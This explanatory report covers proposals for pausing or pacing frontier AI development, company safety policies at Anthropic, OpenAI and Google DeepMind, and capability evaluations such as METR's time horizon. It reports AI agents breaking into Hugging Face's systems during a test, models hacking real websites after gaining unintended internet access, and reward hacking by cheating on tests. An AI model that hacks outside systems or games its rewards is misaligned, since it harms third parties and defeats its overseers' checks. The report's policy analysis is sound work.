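# Safety standards and monitoring that AI companies can adopt now to make a future pause feasible

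## What a pause in AI development is and what it needs in order to work

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop to specified work on artificial intelligence, usually the training of models more capable than any that exist. It would apply to frontier companies, the small number that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who favor a pause, or at least the option of one, want to give researchers time to learn how to control systems that may soon do most of the work of building their successors, and to give governments and the public time to decide what they want from such systems.

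Companies can prepare for a pause without agreeing to one. They can write down in advance what would make them stop, keep records of their computing power, give outside assessors access, and protect their models from theft. The AI Futures Project argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could order American companies to slow down today with hardly any preparation, but that preparation could make the slowdown more effective and less costly.

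### How companies make a frontier model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. A program containing a huge number of adjustable numbers, called the model weights, processes a very large body of text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining runs on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is a poor assistant.

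Reinforcement learning comes next, which *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described as trial and error in pursuit of a reward. The model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This is largely how a text predictor becomes an agent that can work alone for hours. The model can also learn to collect the reward in a way nobody intended, such as by cheating on the test, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

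The company then uses the model internally, often before any customer sees it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Finally, the company releases the finished model and uses computing power to run it for customers, which is known as external inference.

In practice the stages overlap. While one model is in pretraining, an older one may be writing code for the run and generating practice problems for a third. So "stop training" can mean several things, and proposals differ in which activities they would stop.

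The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested setting the limit by the total computation used in a training run, and said that products already on the market could stay there. Such a limit would cover a huge pretraining run, but it may miss a company that keeps improving an existing model through reinforcement learning.

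Other proposals restrict companies' internal use of AI. The AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Its strictest option would require companies to use their computing power only for external inference and leave any remainder idle, which rules out frontier training. Customers would notice very little, and companies would keep earning revenue. The pause would be incomplete, though, because a company could generate training data beforehand and store it for later, and its engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run its existing models.

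### Pause, halt, pacing and delayed release

People use these words loosely, and a good deal of the quarrel over pausing comes from that.

A pause is meant to end on a set date or once a condition is met, whereas a halt has no end date and its condition may never be met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, is closer to a halt. It called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

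Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without necessarily stopping progress. Training can continue, but with less computing power, older AI tools, or compulsory checks along the way. A pause is the most extreme form of pacing, and the AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until regulators have a more precise way to control the pace.

Delaying a release is much weaker than pausing development. In September 2026 OpenAI put off the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Such a delay protects the public from a model that isn't ready, but it doesn't necessarily slow work on the next one, because the company can still use the model internally. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, then unreleased, and the median respondent estimated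 producing about four times as much with it as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Still, a delay that doesn't restrict internal use could widen the gap between what a company can do and what outsiders know about.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months that would be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers set up regulators, an auditing system and a way to track large pools of computing power. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

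No leading company stopped. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that development was continuing rapidly six months later, though the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the organizers had engaged in "virtue signaling" and lost credibility with the developers they needed.

The Future of Life Institute told those who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that to happen. In the same set of answers, it conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months. This problem has never been fully resolved, since a pause that doesn't threaten the leader's position may well be too short to accomplish much.

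By 2026, people inside AI companies were discussing a pause. AI systems were doing a growing part of AI research, which raised the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of frontier companies, followed in July. By one count it had 1,171 signatories, though Fist and Khan, writing on whether to pace AI self-improvement, put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

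The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately, because the world lacks them and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask for a pause, and it left open when the tools should be used. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it the same day.

Some AI companies did pause that summer, though on a small scale. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.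 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars, in a passage that the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quoted in *Pacing consensus*.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace: AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments worldwide. By pacing, he meant that companies would take the time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. He did not mean halting training or technical progress.

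He also explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He had always questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment (whether a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the behaviors that worry people, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

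This argument is persuasive about alignment research but weaker against the rest of the 2023 program. Setting up regulators, auditors and registers of computing power doesn't require a capable model to study, and an earlier start would have been useful by now. The argument also doesn't by itself favor pacing over pausing, because if time with current models is so valuable, a full stop would provide more of it.

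Amodei's objection to a full stop must therefore rest on other grounds, which he gave in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is in some tension with the company's June statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lack of verification would explain why he calls a pause infeasible, but not why he calls it undesirable.

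Another complaint is about who is arguing for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This does not make the argument for pacing wrong, but it is a reason to want measures that outsiders can check.

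### The case for pausing now

Eli Lifland (2026) set out the opposing view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project the day after Amodei's second essay. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if that effort failed and China's leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

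The disagreement is largely about how much time safety work needs. Amodei sees great value in a year or two. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a purely domestic slowdown would be too short. In an earlier illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a domestic regime that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this only to about 40%. These figures are guesses, and the group said it was highly uncertain, but they show why someone with similar estimates would find a domestic slowdown inadequate.

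The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that a pause is feasible. Governments could track advanced chips much as they track nuclear materials, because the supply chain is very narrow: one company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips and Nvidia designs them. The group also cites polls in which almost 70% of people supported a pause, and treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which cut emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99%. Its claim that a ban in the United States alone would be enough, because China is far behind, looks much weaker. Lifland, who is on the same side, does not rely on it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described Chinese models with downloadable weights as closing the gap.

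That gap is also the main worry of people who oppose a unilateral American slowdown. Their other worry is financial, since roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

### What any pause needs

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety, the evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint". A pause draws on all three. Anthropic's June paper named some requirements: a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and each participant must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The list of six needs below builds on those requirements, but it is this report's own and not an established scheme.

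1. A signal that it is time. Without a line fixed beforehand, the argument over whether to stop begins only when stopping has become expensive. Written company thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen) and measures of how much AI research AI itself does can all supply the signal.

2. The ability to stop. The pauses of summer 2026 show that a company can interrupt some of its training for weeks; whether it could hold off for a year, with investors watching, nobody knows. Stopping rules that name who decides, monitoring that can shut down a misbehaving agent, and waiting periods before a new model may help to improve later ones all build this ability.

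3. Proof that others have stopped. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever quietly carries on could inherit the lead. Records of computing power, a shared limit on pretraining loss and evaluators working inside the companies serve this need.

4. Protection against theft and evasion. A rival who copies the weights has the model without having trained it, and a rival can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Security for model weights, monitoring of internal agents and checks on stored-up data address this.

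5. A use for the time. Adler's complaint about the 2026 pauses was that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Incident reports and outside evaluators help show researchers what needs fixing, and waiting periods give them a finished model to examine before it shapes the next.

6. A rule for resuming. A date is the simplest rule, and the six months of 2023 was one, but a date arrives whether or not anybody has fixed anything. Repeated capability tests and safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can supply a better condition, while limits on the pace of restarting guard against a sudden jump from chips and ideas that piled up during the pause.

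## Company rules that say when to stop

Twelve AI companies have published rules about when a model is too dangerous to release or to keep training. Anthropic published the first of these frontier safety policies in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the other eleven companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If one of these companies ever stops work because of a limit it set in advance, that limit will probably be in its frontier safety policy.

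### From a named danger to a decision

The company first names a danger, such as somebody using a model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at the point where a model gives significant help to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree.

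Companies then test whether a model crosses the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a sequence in which companies start with cheap comparisons against older models and move to expensive simulations of an attack only if doubt remains. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, typically security against theft and filters that block dangerous requests, and the company stops if they aren't ready.

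For a pause, it matters whether a company's rule stops training or only release. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) separated the harm people might do by using a model from the harm that could follow from merely possessing one, since a thief might copy it or the model might escape. Filters help with harm from use but do nothing about a stolen copy, so a company that takes theft seriously has to be ready to stop training as well as hold back a release.

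A model can cross a threshold in the middle of a training run, between two tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the alarm at a sixth of the level where the danger would begin. A model that just missed setting off the alarm would then be at no more than two thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, and the company could still stop in time.

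If the alarm went off and the safeguards were ready, training would continue. If they weren't, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It would write better tests if the alarm was false, and keep training paused until the safeguards were in place if it was real. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider whether to delete them.

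### One threshold worked through

In early 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for AI that does AI research, because models that improve their successors might advance faster than anyone could evaluate them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, a model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

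On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for any model clearly better than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the threshold. Version 3 of its policy kept only a higher one that already existed, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new rules, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be far from fully automating research of this kind. Two weeks earlier, it had had trouble ruling out that the same model met the lower threshold.

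Under version 3, Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Approval from both is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating much of the risk anyway.

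The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) redefined the threshold again. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. This definition is much clearer than the February wording, but the threshold could well be crossed only after the acceleration has begun, which is late for a signal to stop.

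### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its original pause clause, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the matching safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so the clause covered more than giant training runs.

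The policy also included a promise to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". This promise attracted less attention than the pause clause but may have been more useful, because a company that has already spent the money it hopes to earn from its next model cannot afford to stop building it. Under the policy, customers would keep the models they already had during a pause, while staff worked on the missing safeguards. The pause would end when those safeguards were finished, rather than on a set date.

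Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

The exception was widened in October 2024. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another company passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The wider exception made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle, but it was in a footnote. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or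 deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further reason. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

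Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its old policy set security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves as a future requirement, but it now lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

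Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
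| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The bottom row is not in Anthropic's own list. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and called this case the most likely one. In the July version, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the list doesn't cover. That allows for a pause in those situations, but a promise to consider pausing is a very weak commitment.

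The commitment in the second row is more promising because it becomes stricter as rivals become safer. If companies could verify each other's safeguards, it would already require Anthropic not to fall behind them. For now, Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals, such as keeping and analyzing logs of all critical AI development work. The company says it will grade itself openly on these goals. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover important internal models as well as public ones.

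Each report has to separate marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Absolute risk is the danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If three companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference, even though the public is in great danger. Anthropic promises to admit when absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small.

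In the first report, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for automated research and "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company concluded that the benefits of its work justified continuing.

The reports are an improvement. Williams and Freund were negative about version 3 at first but warmed to it, partly because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they noted that if a company reports unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead, its report will not cause the alarm that a pause would.

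Version 3 has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to plan for the cost of stopping, which is probably the bigger loss for anyone who wants a pause to be possible. Zvi worried that without such a promise Anthropic won't be prepared to pause, and so won't consider it. The omission is odd because Anthropic still promises to delay in two of the situations above and would need money to do so.

### The same escape route at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

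OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, has a clause much like Anthropic's of 2024. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, any adjustment must not raise the overall level of risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause presumably still applies.

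The condition is less reassuring once a rival's dangerous model is on the market. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already do so, so a second one may seem to add little marginal risk. If several companies have a clause like this, one careless release gives all of them grounds to relax their rules, and each can then point to the others as justification. It would help to require companies to tighten their rules again afterward, and to require someone outside the company to confirm what the rival has done.

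Google DeepMind's main check comes before release. A designated internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This is a firm decision point, but a model that fails could still be useful inside the company. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This is true of theft, because a thief who can choose among similar models will take the least protected one.

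The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) improves early warning. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company added lower capability levels that trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Starting on safeguards sooner makes a company less likely to need to stop. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals.

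### Whether companies have kept their promises

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin described above.

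Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three days don't matter, but the last two lapses are more serious. Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is, and without the margin a company can't be sure of stopping in time. Anthropic explained that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It was also assessing its own work, and it gave no overall score.

Anthropic has kept some smaller promises. It published the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and by April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, both of which were goals from its roadmap. It never had to keep its hardest promise, to stop training, because no capability test required it to while the pause clause was in force. Its pause in the summer of 2026 followed security incidents.

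Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure, not results, so the reviewer could find that every report came out on time even if the risk kept rising.

### A ceiling on risk

A regulator could limit the risk itself instead of watching for particular capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposed a version of this in August 2026. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's access to a company, would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company over the limit would have to slow down or make its work safer, for instance by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by using a design that is safer but ten times less efficient.

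The group's example is a ceiling of roughly 1% per company per month. It assumes three frontier companies and the total risk of 40% that the group guessed for a domestic slowdown. It also assumes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If each company runs the same risk *p* every month, independently of the other companies and of earlier months, the total risk is:

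1 − (1 − *p*)^(3 × 18)

If this equals 40%, *p* is 0.94%, so the group's figure is about right on these assumptions. The same formula gives 2.5% a month for the 75% risk that the group assigned to full speed.

However, the period lasts 18 months if there is no slowdown, and a ceiling would presumably make it longer. The group thinks a domestic slowdown could add about a year at most. Over 30 months, a risk of 1% a month from each company adds up to nearly 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. A fourth company would also raise the total. But if the three companies' models shared the same flaws and always failed together, 1% a month for 18 months would come to only about 17%. A monthly ceiling doesn't cap the total risk unless somebody also limits the number of months and companies.

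The group admits that even 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The proposed ceiling, spread over the hours in a month, is about 14,000 times higher, for an outcome much worse than a plane crash.

This kind of rule is hard to apply because nobody produces the risk estimates it needs. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's outside assessment of AI companies contained no quantitative estimates of risk. Anthropic's description of the risk as "very low but not negligible" could mean either more or less than 1% a month. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use such a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. Monthly estimates could also leave out slower dangers, such as a rival stealing the model.

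Anthropic has moved partway in this direction by replacing fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, which amounts to a safety case. This is sensible when nobody knows what safeguards the next model will need. But an argument is harder to check than a list, because someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Zvi objects that the company making the argument currently also judges it, and that a company with enough at stake can always convince itself.

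### Preparing for a pause or replacing one

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, made the best-known case for these policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that there would be a global pause if everyone shared his views. Since they didn't, he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a bad substitute, such as a temporary ban on large training runs. Under such a ban, companies could keep improving their algorithms and accumulating chips, then rush ahead when it ended.

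A conditional pause seemed to him much easier to agree on, because even people who think the danger is far off can accept a promise to stop when it arrives. Once companies agree that they need to prepare for a pause, people can argue for stricter conditions. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, went further, calling good policies of this kind "basically necessary as a first step" and complaining that pause campaigners had no coherent proposal.

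Critics replied that the rules would never stop anyone. They argued that a company that wants to keep scaling can complete its list of security measures and continue, which few people would call a pause. They also worried that governments would accept voluntary policies instead of something stronger. Karnofsky conceded this risk and said that regulation was necessary and should end up stricter than companies' own rules.

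The evidence is mixed on whether company policies hold back regulation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the policies, so the policies did not prevent regulation. They may have made the laws weaker, though nobody can know what lawmakers would have passed otherwise. The policies have also been better at getting companies to finish safety work than at getting them to stop. Anthropic counts the pressure to finish difficult safety work among the policies' successes, and that pressure came partly from the threat of having to stop.

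The objection that a company can rewrite its own rules has held up best. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, but he granted that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Anthropic's staff seem to have helped create that impression. One commenter on the piece recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

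Some changes to company safety rules attract little notice. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Dropping its pause commitment drew more scrutiny, since the board had to approve the change, the company had to publish it, and Time reported that Anthropic had abandoned its flagship safety pledge. The prospect of that scrutiny evidently did not deter Anthropic, which dropped the commitment before it had delayed any training.

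Anthropic nearly concedes the point in version 3. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

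## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A rule that requires a company to stop at a certain level of ability works only if somebody notices when a model gets there. Companies check for this with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in a dangerous field. The tests show fairly well that one model is better than another, but they are much less reliable for showing that a model is still below a dangerous level, which a company has to know to apply a stopping rule.

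### How testers build an evaluation

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies and outside specialists first describe how someone might use a model to do severe harm. They then look for the bottlenecks, the steps where most people who try fail. If amateurs who want a biological weapon usually fail because they lack laboratory skill, the test should show whether a model can make up for that lack. If it can't, the company can treat the risk as low, provided the specialists picked the right bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on that choice, because volunteers attempt a safe version of a long stretch of the attack. Some have the model's help and some don't, and testers compare how many in each group succeed.

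Every test needs human scores for comparison. A model that answers 70% of a set of biology questions could be better than most experts or worse than an amateur with a search engine, and evaluators can only find out which by giving people the same test.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They give the model tools, phrase the same question in several ways, and check whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal to answer. They look for test questions in the training data too, since a model that has seen the answers will score too high.

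Finally, the company sets its warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability, as Anthropic intended to do with its sixfold margin. The right margin depends on how fast models improve and how accurately anyone can measure their capabilities.

### Biology, hacking and research

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring about those models, and it is a reason not to read too much into models' very high scores on written tests. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and the results appeared in February 2026, when companies had already released much better models than the ones the novices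 used. Laboratory trials are the most realistic kind of test but also the slowest, which makes them hard to use as an alarm.

Hacking is easier to score, because a model either gets into the target system or doesn't. But the test can cause the damage it was meant to predict, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had a similar problem. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, says that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the OpenAI incident prompted it to review its records. Zvi also thought it odd that the company's core list of threats still left out cyberattacks.

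Tests for autonomous research measure how much of the work of building AI a model could do alone. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and recorded its observations on September 23, 2026. It judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main test evidence was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based this judgment partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

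METR later had much more inside information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Models still do badly at some of the judgment that research requires. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to work on is the last part of AI research that models master, these are the results to watch. They are expensive to repeat because people have to do the scoring.

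### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast models are improving in general, which tests of particular dangers don't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

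METR computes the horizon in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It connects the model to tools and tries out the arrangement on a small practice set of tasks, fixing failures that have nothing to do with ability.
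3. It runs the model six times on every task in a separate test set, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic one. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. With a steepness of 1, chosen here for simplicity, it would be a quarter as long.

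In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The pace has since increased to a doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

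A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires who know nothing about the project, and most real work is messier than METR's test tasks. Horizons also vary by field. In January 2026, METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

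Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from general test scores with those companies report from their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A company that based its stopping rule on the extrapolated figure might stop much too early, and would then have an excuse to drop the rule.

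METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test for the possibility that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

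Increasing a model's time horizon tenfold is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid progress after 2023 was therefore easier than it looked. This gives less reason to discount current progress, because today's best models passed that range long ago.

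### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's test takes at least a week or two per model and covers mostly software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which instead combines results from many existing tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

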